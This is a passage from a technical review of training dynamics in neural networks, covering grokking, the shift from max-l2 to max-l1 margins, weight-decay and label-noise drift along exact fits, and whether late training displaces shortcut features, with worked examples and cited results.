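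A network with large $\alpha$ first approaches the maximum $\ell_2$-margin solution and leaves it only when $\log(1/\epsilon)$ becomes comparable to $\alpha^D$. If the same training examples keep the lowest scores throughout, the network then moves smoothly through intermediate solutions to the maximum $\ell_1$-margin solution.

In their simulations with two layers and three training points, a network with $\alpha = 100$ had moved only slightly away from the $\ell_2$ solution at a loss of about $10^{-8700}$. Even a network with $\alpha = 1$ got close to the $\ell_1$ solution only at a loss of about $10^{-434}$. A prediction can change much earlier. In the two-input example with $\alpha = 1$, it switches at a loss of about $1.6\times10^{-7}$.

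Smaller initial weights don't solve the problem, because the network then moves more directly to the $\ell_1$ solution and never settles near the $\ell_2$ one. So only a narrow range of scales can produce a switch. Judging by the values of $\mu$ in these simulations, a two-layer network that stops at a loss of $10^{-7}$ is still very close to the $\ell_2$ solution if $\alpha$ is about 3, and is already close to the $\ell_1$ solution if $\alpha$ is about 0.1. For values of $\alpha$ in between, it ends at a mixture of the two. Moroshko and colleagues also conclude that neither limit describes training at reasonable scales and losses.

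In their experiments, the late path wasn't always simple. The network left the predicted path when the examples with the lowest scores changed during training. Some three-layer networks first moved toward the $\ell_1$ solution, then turned toward one that favors few inputs even more strongly. Extra depth does make the late solution easier to reach, because training can get close to it at a lower accuracy.

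### Drift along the exact fits

Weight decay matters more under squared loss, because gradient flow without it stops at the first exact fit. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) study training with a small weight decay penalty of strength $\lambda$. They assume that training without the penalty would converge, and that the solutions around its endpoint form a smooth surface of local minima. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay. Then, over times of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along the surface in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest.

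The regression example from the first section shows both phases. Without a penalty, gradient descent from $(4, 0)$ stops at $(4.2, 0.4)$. With a small penalty, the weights continue along the line of exact fits, approximately as

$$w(t) = (1, 2) + 1.6\,e^{-\lambda t}\,(2, -1).$$

For $\lambda = 0.001$, the prediction on the probe $(1, 0)$ falls from 4.2 just after the first fit to 2.2 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 1.02 at $t = 5{,}000$. With $\lambda = 0$, it stays at 4.2. The penalty therefore creates the late preference rather than only speeding it up. Noise in the training labels can also cause drift along exact fits, even without a weight penalty.

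Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that linear regression with weight decay can show the full pattern of grokking: an early fit to the training data, a long period of poor generalization, and eventually an arbitrarily small test error. They also bound the delay in terms of the training settings. Because the features in linear regression are fixed, a delayed switch under weight decay does not prove that a network has left the lazy regime.

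Boursier and colleagues observed the same two phases in nonlinear models. They trained one network to complete a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three from half of its entries. The network fitted those entries by about $t = 1$, but the matrix it produced had many large singular values. From about $t = 100$, all but three of these began to shrink toward zero, and by about $t = 10^4$ the network had recovered the true matrix. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained on ten points, similarly went from a complicated curve to one with few kinks.

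Boursier and colleagues' theory doesn't need large initial weights or a homogeneous network, and it describes the whole drift, whereas Lyu and colleagues' theorems describe the solutions before and after the switch. The two are consistent. In the multiplication table, $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$ largely cancel, so the weights can shrink along the exact fits for a long time, and the predictions change little until near the end of the drift. The extra factor $\log\alpha$ in Lyu and colleagues' formula accounts for the time that exponential decay needs to undo the large initial scale. Boursier and colleagues' theory excludes classifiers on separable data, whose weights would grow forever without the penalty. It also doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm improves generalization.

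Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression can't occur without weight decay. The polynomial network of Kumar and colleagues still had training error when it began to generalize, so it isn't a clear counterexample. The claim is more convincing for networks that have already reached an exact fit and follow gradient flow.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) extends the analysis of squared loss with weight decay to a broad class of networks with skip connections. Its bounds allow delayed generalization when the training error becomes small long before the predictions become smooth between the training points. The network must then stay close to an exact fit for long enough and behave approximately like a homogeneous network.

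### Changing weight decay for a short time

If weight decay mainly sets how fast the network switches solutions, changing it briefly should alter when the network generalizes but not which solution it reaches. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested this on two parity tasks and addition modulo 67, using AdamW and cross-entropy. At many points between when the network first fit the training data and when it generalized, Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it.

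Changing weight decay early in the plateau had irregular effects. With later changes, even those made while test accuracy was still at chance, more weight decay made the network generalize sooner and less made it generalize later, in proportion to the change. Lin and Wang also compared the changed and unchanged networks when both had reached 95% test accuracy. After late changes, test loss barely rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights, which suggests that the networks had found essentially the same solution. After early changes, a region of high loss often lay between them. So early in the plateau, weight decay can affect which solution the network reaches, while later it mostly affects when the network generalizes.

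All these runs had substantial weight decay throughout, so they don't show what would happen without it. For their main task, Lin and Wang kept only the 105 of 1,000 runs that had a long plateau and a sharp rise in accuracy. In the runs they analysed on that task, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the first fit for the whole plateau, so a steady decline in the norm can't explain when these networks generalize. Weight decay must be acting in some other way, perhaps by shrinking some weights while the loss makes others grow.

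## Whether a late switch needs cross-entropy loss

The theory of margin drift suggests that a late switch without weight decay needs cross-entropy or a similar loss. Training with cross-entropy on separable data never stops changing the weights, whereas gradient flow on squared loss stops at the first exact fit. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes this halt in neural networks.

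The claim about cross-entropy fails when labels contradict each other. If each of two labels is flipped with probability $p$ during training, the expected loss is lowest at a finite score, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 1.39 for $p = 0.2$. Rounding can also stop training, as it does in softmax collapse.

The claim about squared loss is correct for gradient flow once the network fits the targets exactly. But a network can classify every training example correctly before then, as the modular-addition network of Kumar and colleagues did. Suppose the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for two others. Outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 classify the example correctly but still have a squared error of 0.54, compared with 1 for outputs of zero.

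### Remaining error in modular arithmetic

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained two-layer networks with squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and no regularization. They grokked consistently on many modular tasks, given enough data and time. For addition modulo $p$, Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. Given the numbers $a$ and $b$, hidden unit $k$ computes

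$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p} + \cos\frac{2\pi k b}{p}\right)^2,$$

with a random phase added to each angle. Expanding the square produces a wave in $a + b$. The output for answer $c$ adds up terms of the form $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which reinforce each other when $c$ is the correct answer and otherwise nearly cancel. Gradient descent found approximately these weights.

The network did not yet have the periodic features when it first overfitted. After that, its training loss fell slowly, then slightly faster while the features formed and test accuracy rose. Gromov's explanation is that at some point only the right features can reduce the training loss further. In other runs the training loss levelled off and the network kept its memorizing solution, as one would expect if that solution already fit the training data almost exactly.

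In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) used AdamW to train a similar network on 35% of the pairs in addition modulo 97. At step 8,000, training accuracy was about 98% and test accuracy was below 5%. Training accuracy reached 100% only during the switch, so there was no earlier exact fit at which training could have stopped. Weight decay evidently did not drive this switch, since test accuracy reached 95% after an average of 12,700 steps without it and 13,400 steps with a weight decay of 0.1.

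Cross-entropy gave no clear advantage. At the same learning rate of 0.001, only one of five cross-entropy networks grokked within 100,000 steps. All of them grokked at higher learning rates, after about 27,500 steps at 0.003 and about 10,100 at 0.01. The two losses led to different final solutions. The squared-loss networks needed 122 to 127 of the 128 directions in their first-layer weights to keep their outputs within 10% of the original values, while the cross-entropy networks needed only 70 to 81. Mehendale and Chopra explain that squared loss requires the network to reproduce the whole target, including every frequency in it, whereas cross-entropy only requires the correct output to be the largest.

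The squared-loss networks also kept changing long after they had generalized. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value of the first layer roughly doubled. By then the gradients were so small that AdamW behaved like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. After step 50,000, the typical margin, meaning the correct output's lead over the highest wrong one, rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. So the weights can grow a great deal under squared loss without the margins growing.

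### A theorem for squared loss without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a delayed switch can occur under squared loss and gradient flow with no weight decay. Each input has one weak but perfectly reliable core feature, $\varepsilon y$, where $y = \pm1$ is the label. It also has $d$ nuisance features $z$, which are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The model is

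$$f(x) = uv\,\varepsilon y + w\cdot z.$$

With $n$ examples, the nuisance features match some of the labels by chance, and their weights $w$ adjust quickly to exploit this. If $d < n$, these features cannot fit all the labels exactly. They leave a fraction of about $\rho = 1 - d/n$ of the squared error, and this remaining error trains the core feature. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, the core coefficient $\theta = \varepsilon uv$ then follows approximately

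$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta(1 - \theta).$$

A weak core feature (small $\varepsilon$) therefore takes a long time to learn. If test accuracy reaches its target when $\theta = \delta$, the wait is about

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the initial value of $\theta$.

With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\theta_0 = 0.1$, the paper's large-sample formulas predict that the nuisance weights alone bring training accuracy to about 99.96%, while test accuracy is about 51%. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires $\theta \approx 0.83$, which takes about 1,900 units of time. In simulations with these numbers of examples and features, the measured times agreed with the theory.

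The theorem describes a limit in which $n$ and $n - d$ both grow without bound, $d/n$ approaches a constant of at most 1, and $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $\rho$. When $d/n$ approaches 1, the theorem requires an even weaker core feature, and generalization comes even later than the learning of that feature. Weight decay can be zero, and too much of it prevents the switch. In the example above, even a weight decay of 0.001 keeps test accuracy below 95% forever.

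If $d > n$, the nuisance features can fit the labels exactly. Gradient flow then stops with the core feature barely learned, and test accuracy stays near 50%. Whether the model switches therefore depends on whether its first solution can remove all the error.

When $d < n$, the model of Gning and Dohmatob switches because this lowers the loss, as in the polynomial networks of Kumar and colleagues. The model could never reach an equally low loss with the nuisance features alone. It is simpler than those networks in that it receives the core feature ready-made and only has to learn to rely on it.

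### Noise that moves a network along its exact fits

Label noise can cause a switch even after the network fits the data exactly. In label-noise training, each step adds a new random error to the target, so individual steps still move the weights even though the average gradient is zero.

The regression example from the first section shows where these steps lead. The input is $(1, 2)$, the target is 5, and each coefficient is $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let $e$ be the prediction minus the noisy target. One step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u_j$ by $1 - 2\eta e x_j$ and $v_j$ by $1 + 2\eta e x_j$, so

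$$u_j v_j \;\to\; \bigl(1 - 4\eta^2 e^2 x_j^2\bigr)\,u_j v_j.$$

Gradient flow would keep this product constant. With label noise of $\pm\sigma$, $e^2$ averages about $\sigma^2$ near an exact fit, so the product shrinks at a rate of $4\eta^2\sigma^2x_j^2$ per step. The noise gradually removes the influence of the starting scale, and faster for inputs with larger values.

When every $u_j$ and $v_j$ starts at 1, gradient descent first fits the example with coefficients of about $(0.92, 2.04)$. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this takes a few hundred steps. The noise then moves the coefficients to about $(2.80, 1.10)$ after a million steps and $(4.32, 0.34)$ after two million, on the way to $(5, 0)$. The prediction for the probe input $(1, 0)$ rises from 0.92 toward 5. A small weight decay would instead move the coefficients toward $(0, 2.5)$ and lower this prediction toward 0.

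The noise favours $(5, 0)$ because it is the flattest exact fit. Blanc and colleagues show that, among exact fits, label noise favours those with a small average squared gradient of the output,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_\theta f(\theta; x_i)\|^2,$$

which at an exact fit equals the total curvature of the loss. In the example, this quantity is about 54 at the first fit, 40 at $(0, 2.5)$ and 20 at $(5, 0)$. In a model with fixed features it is the same for every exact fit, so label noise has no preference there.

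*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains why the drift takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps in general. The noise pushes the weights away from the set of exact fits and the loss pulls them back, so they fluctuate at a distance of about $\sqrt\eta$ from it. Because the curvature varies along the set, these fluctuations produce a small average gradient along it, proportional to the squared distance and so to $\eta$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the weights by about $\eta^2$ in that direction. If the step size is ten times smaller, the drift takes a hundred times as many steps, and in the limit of gradient flow it disappears.

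Li and colleagues also prove that this drift can take a network out of the kernel regime. They use the same $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ model for a target with only $\kappa$ nonzero coefficients out of $d$, and random Gaussian or $\pm1$ inputs. Label-noise training with small enough steps recovers the target with high probability from almost any starting point, using on the order of $\kappa\ln d$ examples. For $\pm1$ inputs, all features have the same scale, so the flattest exact fit also has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Gradient descent that stays in the kernel regime needs on the order of $d$ examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 500 Gaussian examples, its expected test error is at least 95% of the error from always predicting zero, however long it trains. If five coefficients are nonzero, $\kappa\ln d$ is about 46, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

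A late switch can happen with squared loss and no weight decay. Blanc and colleagues used this setup to try to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank five from 2,500 random measurements. Training error quickly approached zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise, but with the noise it then fell to zero over a time that scaled like $1/\eta^2$.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) obtained a similar result with an image classifier in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They started a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from two solutions that fitted all the training data but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. Training with randomly flipped labels and no weight decay raised both accuracies to within about 1% of that reached by ordinary training from random weights. This experiment used cross-entropy, but flipped labels give the loss a minimum at finite logits, so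 unbounded margins can't explain the improvement.

It is less clear whether label noise counts as an implicit bias. Someone who adds it to improve generalization is using an explicit regularizer. Ordinary minibatch noise is implicit, but under squared loss it vanishes at an exact fit, because every example's gradient is zero there. But Blanc and colleagues point out that adding label noise of $\pm\delta$ is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a dataset that contains each example twice, with labels $y + \delta$ and $y - \delta$. Data with contradictory labels can produce the drift without anyone adding noise. Other kinds of noise may not lead to a fixed preference. Damian and colleagues construct a case in which minibatch noise makes the weights cycle forever.

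A finite step size alone can also keep gradient descent from settling at an exact fit. In the regression example, gradient descent can't settle at the first fit if $\eta$ exceeds $2/54$, or about 0.037, but it can settle at the flattest one if $\eta$ is below 0.1. This effect stops once the weights reach a fit flat enough for the step size. Lyu and colleagues also mention sharpness reduction as a possible source of late bias, but expect a less abrupt switch than with weight decay.

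### Which switches need growing margins

The main sources of late movement differ in their pace and in the solutions they favour:

| Loss | Source of continued movement | Typical time scale | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, separable data | Gradient that never vanishes | Distance to the limit shrinks like $1/\log t$ in linear classifiers | Large margin |
| Squared | Remaining training error | $1/(\varepsilon\rho)$ in the core-feature model | Lower training loss |
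| Squared | Fresh label noise | $1/\eta^2$ steps | Flatter exact fits |
| Either | Weight decay | $1/\lambda$, longer from large initial weights | Small weights, or a large margin with cross-entropy |

The weight-decay time scale also appears in a nonlinear network trained with squared loss. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) trained a network on addition modulo 17 and found that the excess test loss fell at a rate of 0.00045 per step late in training. The predicted rate was 0.0006, which is how fast weight decay shrinks the weights at the learning rate and momentum used.

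A switch needs unbounded margins when both solutions classify the training data correctly and gradient descent favours the second only because the logits keep growing. The classifier with ten training points is a clear example, because its probe prediction never changes if the norm stays fixed at 2.4. Chizat and Bach's wide network, which moved from one maximum-margin classifier to another, is probably also an example. Grokking on modular arithmetic doesn't need unbounded margins, since it also occurs under squared loss without weight decay.

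Nearly all of this evidence concerns late gains. Turnbull and Simon's models do lose a good solution under squared loss, but they lose it by removing training error. In the matrix and image experiments with label noise, the flatter solution generalized better. In principle, a flatter solution could also generalize worse. If the correct answer for the probe input $(1, 0)$ were 1, label noise would turn a nearly correct prediction of 0.92 into 5. The most direct test for copying in the handwritten-character experiment would be to repeat the training with squared loss and see whether copying still fades.

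## Whether late training displaces shortcut features learned early

Most of the late switches described so far improve a network's answers on new data. We can use shortcut features to test whether that improvement is dependable. A shortcut feature is easy to learn and predicts the label of most training examples, but is unreliable elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird images, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background instead of the bird, which is the reliable feature. Testing a network on exceptions, such as waterbirds over land, shows which of the two it uses.

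Networks often learn the shortcut first. Late training can then displace it or entrench it, depending mainly on whether the network can fit the exceptions to the shortcut without using the reliable feature. The shortcut gives these exceptions low scores, and cross-entropy concentrates its gradient on low-scoring examples, so the slow drift toward larger margins can favour the reliable feature. But the shortcut can also be an easy way to increase the margin, in which case the same drift entrenches it.

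### A classifier that outgrows its shortcut

Take a linear classifier with two inputs. The reliable input is the label itself, $y = \pm1$. The shortcut is $Bz$, where $z = \pm1$ agrees with the label in 90% of examples and the factor $B = 10$ makes it quick to learn. Let $s$ be $B$ times the shortcut's weight, and let $r$ be the weight of the reliable input. Ordinary examples then have score $r + s$ and exceptions have score $r - s$. With the exponential loss, gradient flow gives

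$$\frac{ds}{dt} = B^2 e^{-r}\bigl(0.9\,e^{-s} - 0.1\,e^{s}\bigr), \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = e^{-r}\bigl(0.9\,e^{-s} + 0.1\,e^{s}\bigr).$$

Starting from zero, $s$ rises almost at once to $\frac{1}{2}\log 9 \approx 1.10$, where the gradients from ordinary examples and exceptions cancel. After that, $r$ grows like $\log(1 + 0.6t)$. The classifier gets every exception wrong until about $t = 3.3$ and every one right afterward. At $t = 1{,}000$, the reliable input contributes 6.4 to the score and the shortcut still contributes 1.1.

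Late training does displace the shortcut here. The maximum-margin direction puts no weight on the shortcut, because any such weight lowers the score of the exceptions. But the shortcut's weight never shrinks, and it loses influence only because the other weight grows.

### How noise lets the shortcut survive

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied the same problem with extra inputs that contain only Gaussian noise. They trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, again with $B = 10$ and 90% agreement. It reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 epochs. On new exceptions alone, accuracy was about 30%. The classifier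 had fitted the exceptions in its training set using their noise.

A rough calculation with 5,000 training examples, ten of which are exceptions, and 1,000 noise inputs shows why the margin favours this. The reliable input alone gives every example a score of 1 with weights of norm 1. We then leave that input out and set the noise weights to 0.0045 times the sum of the ten exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

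A noise vector's inner product with itself is about 1,000, while its inner product with another noise vector is typically about 30 in size. The noise weights therefore raise each exception's score by about 4.5, but shift each ordinary example's score up or down by only about 0.45, or about 1.7 at worst. A shortcut weight of 0.27 then adds 2.7 to the ordinary scores and subtracts 2.7 from the exceptions' scores. Every training example ends up with a score of about 1 or more, and the weights have a norm of only 0.52. This classifier has nearly twice the margin of the reliable one, yet it gets almost every new exception wrong because the new noise doesn't match the noise in the training exceptions.

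Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $k$ the number of exceptions and $d$ the number of inputs. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that if

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \frac{1}{3n}$, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the reliable input does. The classifier then does no better than chance on new exceptions. The result doesn't require more weights than examples, so overparameterization isn't the cause. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, and its conditions cover the experiment with 300 inputs only if $C_1$ is below about 0.4.

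Both classifiers can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so gradient descent's tendency to reach one rather than the other is a true implicit bias, and it preserves the early solution. Late training changes the classifier only by memorizing the exceptions.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur identified geometric properties of data that make maximum-margin classifiers put some weight on a shortcut. Puli and colleagues object that some weight on the shortcut does not necessarily cause errors, and give an example where test accuracy is still 100%. The two-input classifier above also keeps its shortcut weight and makes no mistakes.

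### Losses that aim for equal margins

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature can give every example the same score, while one that relies on the shortcut scores ordinary examples higher than exceptions to the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear problem with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier must use only the reliable input to give every training example the same positive score. They therefore propose four losses that stop rewarding increases in an example's score once it is large enough.

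All four methods are explicit regularizers. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss on an example is lowest at a score of about 2.8. Another multiplies the score $m$ by $1 - \sigma(m/T)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $T$ is a constant, before computing the cross-entropy. This product is largest when $m \approx 1.28\,T$, so increasing a score beyond that point raises the loss. The other two penalize large scores in slightly different ways.

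The same theorem implies that, in this linear problem, gradient flow on squared loss would also end up using only the reliable input. With targets of $\pm1$, an exact fit gives all examples equal margins, and with fewer inputs than examples there is only one such fit. With cross-entropy, gradient flow can instead end up relying mostly on the shortcut. Gning and Dohmatob's core-feature model also behaves differently depending on whether there are fewer or more features than examples.

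Puli and colleagues tested their losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and CivilComments, where the label is whether a comment is toxic and the shortcut is whether it mentions demographic groups. They measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and shortcut that the network classifies least accurately.

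| Training loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Score damping | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The other two losses also beat cross-entropy on all three datasets. The results are averages over only two runs, but the advantage remained when the researchers chose settings without using shortcut labels.

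These experiments provide little evidence about late training, because Puli and colleagues used weight decay and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Their best cross-entropy network on CelebA came from epoch 13, when the loss was still about 0.4 and similar for ordinary examples and exceptions. A run with a different learning rate and weight decay reached a lower training loss, but its worst-group accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and strong weight decay help by keeping the margins from growing. That would fit the linear theory, but the runs differed in their settings as well as their training time.

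### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), who introduced spectral decoupling, propose a different explanation in *Gradient Starvation*. They argue that once a network has learned one feature, too little gradient remains for it to learn the others. For instance, when the shortcut gives an ordinary example a lead of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else than it did at the start. Puli and colleagues point out that the theory behind this argument relies on an assumption that their linear problem violates, although the spectral decoupling penalty still works there.

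In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give examples of features that networks never learn. They joined pairs of images, placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four kinds of image network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change the networks' predictions or even their logits. One of these networks could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

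In a further experiment, the simple feature was a single number whose sign predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each complex feature predicted the label perfectly, but its range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the classes. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions, much like the linear classifier with noise inputs.

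Shah and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network learns a simple linear feature and nearly ignores a harder one. But the theorem covers only a constant number of steps, and it uses hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once an example's score is high enough. The result explains the early preference but can't rule out a later change under cross-entropy. Puli and colleagues similarly object that a bias toward simple features describes early training but doesn't explain why the better feature stays unlearned.

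A network that combined the simple and complex features would have a larger margin than one that used only the simple feature. The late margin bias should therefore work against the simple feature in these experiments, whereas in Puli and colleagues' problem it favors the shortcut. The direction of the bias depends on the data, and even when it works against the shortcut, it may be too slow to have any effect before training ends.

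### A shortcut that the network keeps but stops relying on

A network that sees new examples at every step can't memorize the exceptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this case for a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss. Each input has $d$ entries of $\pm1$. The label is the XOR of the first two entries, $-x_1x_2$, which is $1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. The third entry is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

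At first, the shortcut and the XOR signal both grow exponentially in the hidden neurons. The shortcut is linear, so its initial push is about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the XOR signal's. Once the shortcut gives ordinary examples large margins, their gradients shrink and the XOR signal almost stops growing.

The theorem covers the case where exceptions become very rare as $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. It applies to training that lasts about as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. By then, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. So the shortcut delays learning of the reliable feature, but the theorem doesn't establish how long the delay lasts.

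If exceptions make up a constant share of the data, they eventually limit the shortcut. When the shortcut alone determines the score, its best contribution is $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. A larger one would cost more on the exceptions than it gains on the ordinary examples. The exceptions then keep a large gradient, which the network can reduce only by learning XOR. In a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the signal grows exponentially at rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$ from this point on. If it starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times for it to overtake the shortcut:

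| Share of exceptions | Score from the shortcut alone | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 570 |

The simulations use a learning rate of 0.05, so one unit of time is 20 steps. Rare exceptions delay the switch by a large factor but don't prevent it.

Simulations with small networks support this account. When exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both the exceptions and the other examples perfectly. Ordinary loss reduction explains the switch, because the shortcut alone can't bring the cross-entropy below about 0.33 when 10% of examples are exceptions.

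The shortcut remained in the network even then. Some neurons specialized in XOR and others kept the shortcut, so the two features ended up in separate subnetworks. Qiu, Kuang and Goel had already found the same separation experimentally in *Complexity Matters* (2024).

The two-input classifier suggests why the shortcut stays. Once the reliable feature dominates the score, the gradients from examples that fit the shortcut and from the exceptions cancel when the shortcut's weight is $\gamma^*/2$, or about 1.1 if 10% of examples are exceptions. After that, no net gradient pushes the weight toward zero, and all the gradients keep shrinking.

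### Colour first, digits later

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report a clearer reversal. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with colour matching the label in 90% of the images. When colour and digit disagreed, the networks classified images by colour at first and by digit later. Colour explained 25% of the variation between images and digit class explained 17%, which helps explain why the networks learned colour first.

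Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, and training with smaller batches made it rely less. The effect of noise is consistent with Puli and colleagues' account, since noise gives the network another way to fit the exceptions. But noise also makes the digits harder to recognize, and Li, Gai and Zhang themselves show that enough noise can hide a weak feature. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

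The evidence on batch size is also less clear than it first appears. At the end of training, the gradients for individual images still grouped by colour with full batches, but grouped by digit class with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with batches of 128, on images with the same 90% colour match. A classifier that used only colour would get 90%. Even if all the full-batch network's errors were on images where colour and digit disagreed, it labelled about 71% of those images correctly, so its predictions had also mostly switched to following the digit. And if both runs lasted the same number of epochs, the small-batch network also took many more steps.

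One theory treats each training image as a player that uses either a colour strategy or a digit strategy. An image's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. With full batches, every image interacts with the average of the whole population, which favours colour if the network has already learned it well. By chance, some small batches contain many digit-strategy images. Their shared update benefits all of them, which lets the digit strategy spread.

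This mechanism could displace shortcut features, but it doesn't follow from gradient descent alone. The theory assumes squared loss, separate subnetworks for colour and digit that exist from early in training, and a rule for how the network changes the strategy it uses for each image. Its conclusions about which strategy the network ends up using depend on all these assumptions.

### Fading in behaviour and fading in representation

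A shortcut's influence on a network's behaviour fades when the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut, the network can't easily fit them without the reliable feature, and training lasts long enough. The two-input classifier and the XOR network with common exceptions meet these conditions, and the coloured digits probably do too. If the network can memorize the exceptions instead, the shortcut can persist indefinitely.

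The shortcut also survives if it always matches the label. In the two-input classifier, every gradient then points along $(10, 1)$, so the shortcut contributes 100 times as much to the score as the reliable input throughout training. Losses that equalize the margins wouldn't help, because the shortcut now gives equal margins too. Shah and colleagues' network for digits and vehicles is in the same position.

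A shortcut fades from a network's representation only if something actively removes it. In the two-input classifier, squared loss does this, much as it did in the polynomial networks of Kumar and colleagues, but cross-entropy does not. When 10% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut, its contribution under squared loss first rises to 0.8 and then follows $0.8(1 - r)$, so it disappears as $r$ approaches its target of 1.

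A hidden layer can keep the shortcut even if the output no longer depends on it. Li, Gai and Zhang froze a trained network and fitted new output layers to the 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. Three neurons were enough to predict the digit class, and another still encoded the colour. This shows that the information was available, but the network may not have used it. Colour is also easy to read from the image, so a hidden neuron might encode it without any training on colour.

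The reliable feature can also be missing from the representation. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each group of layers contributed to the errors that a shortcut caused. They trained image networks in parallel on data with and without the shortcut, while the networks shared some of their layers. The errors came from more than one group. In networks that started from pretrained weights, the early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, while the deep layers mainly failed to preserve features that would have been useful without it.

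Tsoy and Konstantinov call this failure "forgetting", but they compare different networks rather than different times in one run, so their comparison doesn't show that a network first learned the reliable features and then lost them. The failure does affect how easily one could repair the network. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network already has neurons for XOR, so retraining its output layer could give them more weight. If the deep layers never preserved the reliable feature, retraining the output layer alone can't recover it.

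## Semantic structure that appears before neural collapse

Late training can also remove similarities in how a network represents inputs if the labels don't reflect them. A red circle and a red square share a color, but a classifier that must give each its own label gains nothing in the end by keeping them close together. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, found that small transformers first place such inputs near each other and later move them apart. The early arrangement of internal vectors fades, but this can happen without any loss of ability.

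### Neural collapse

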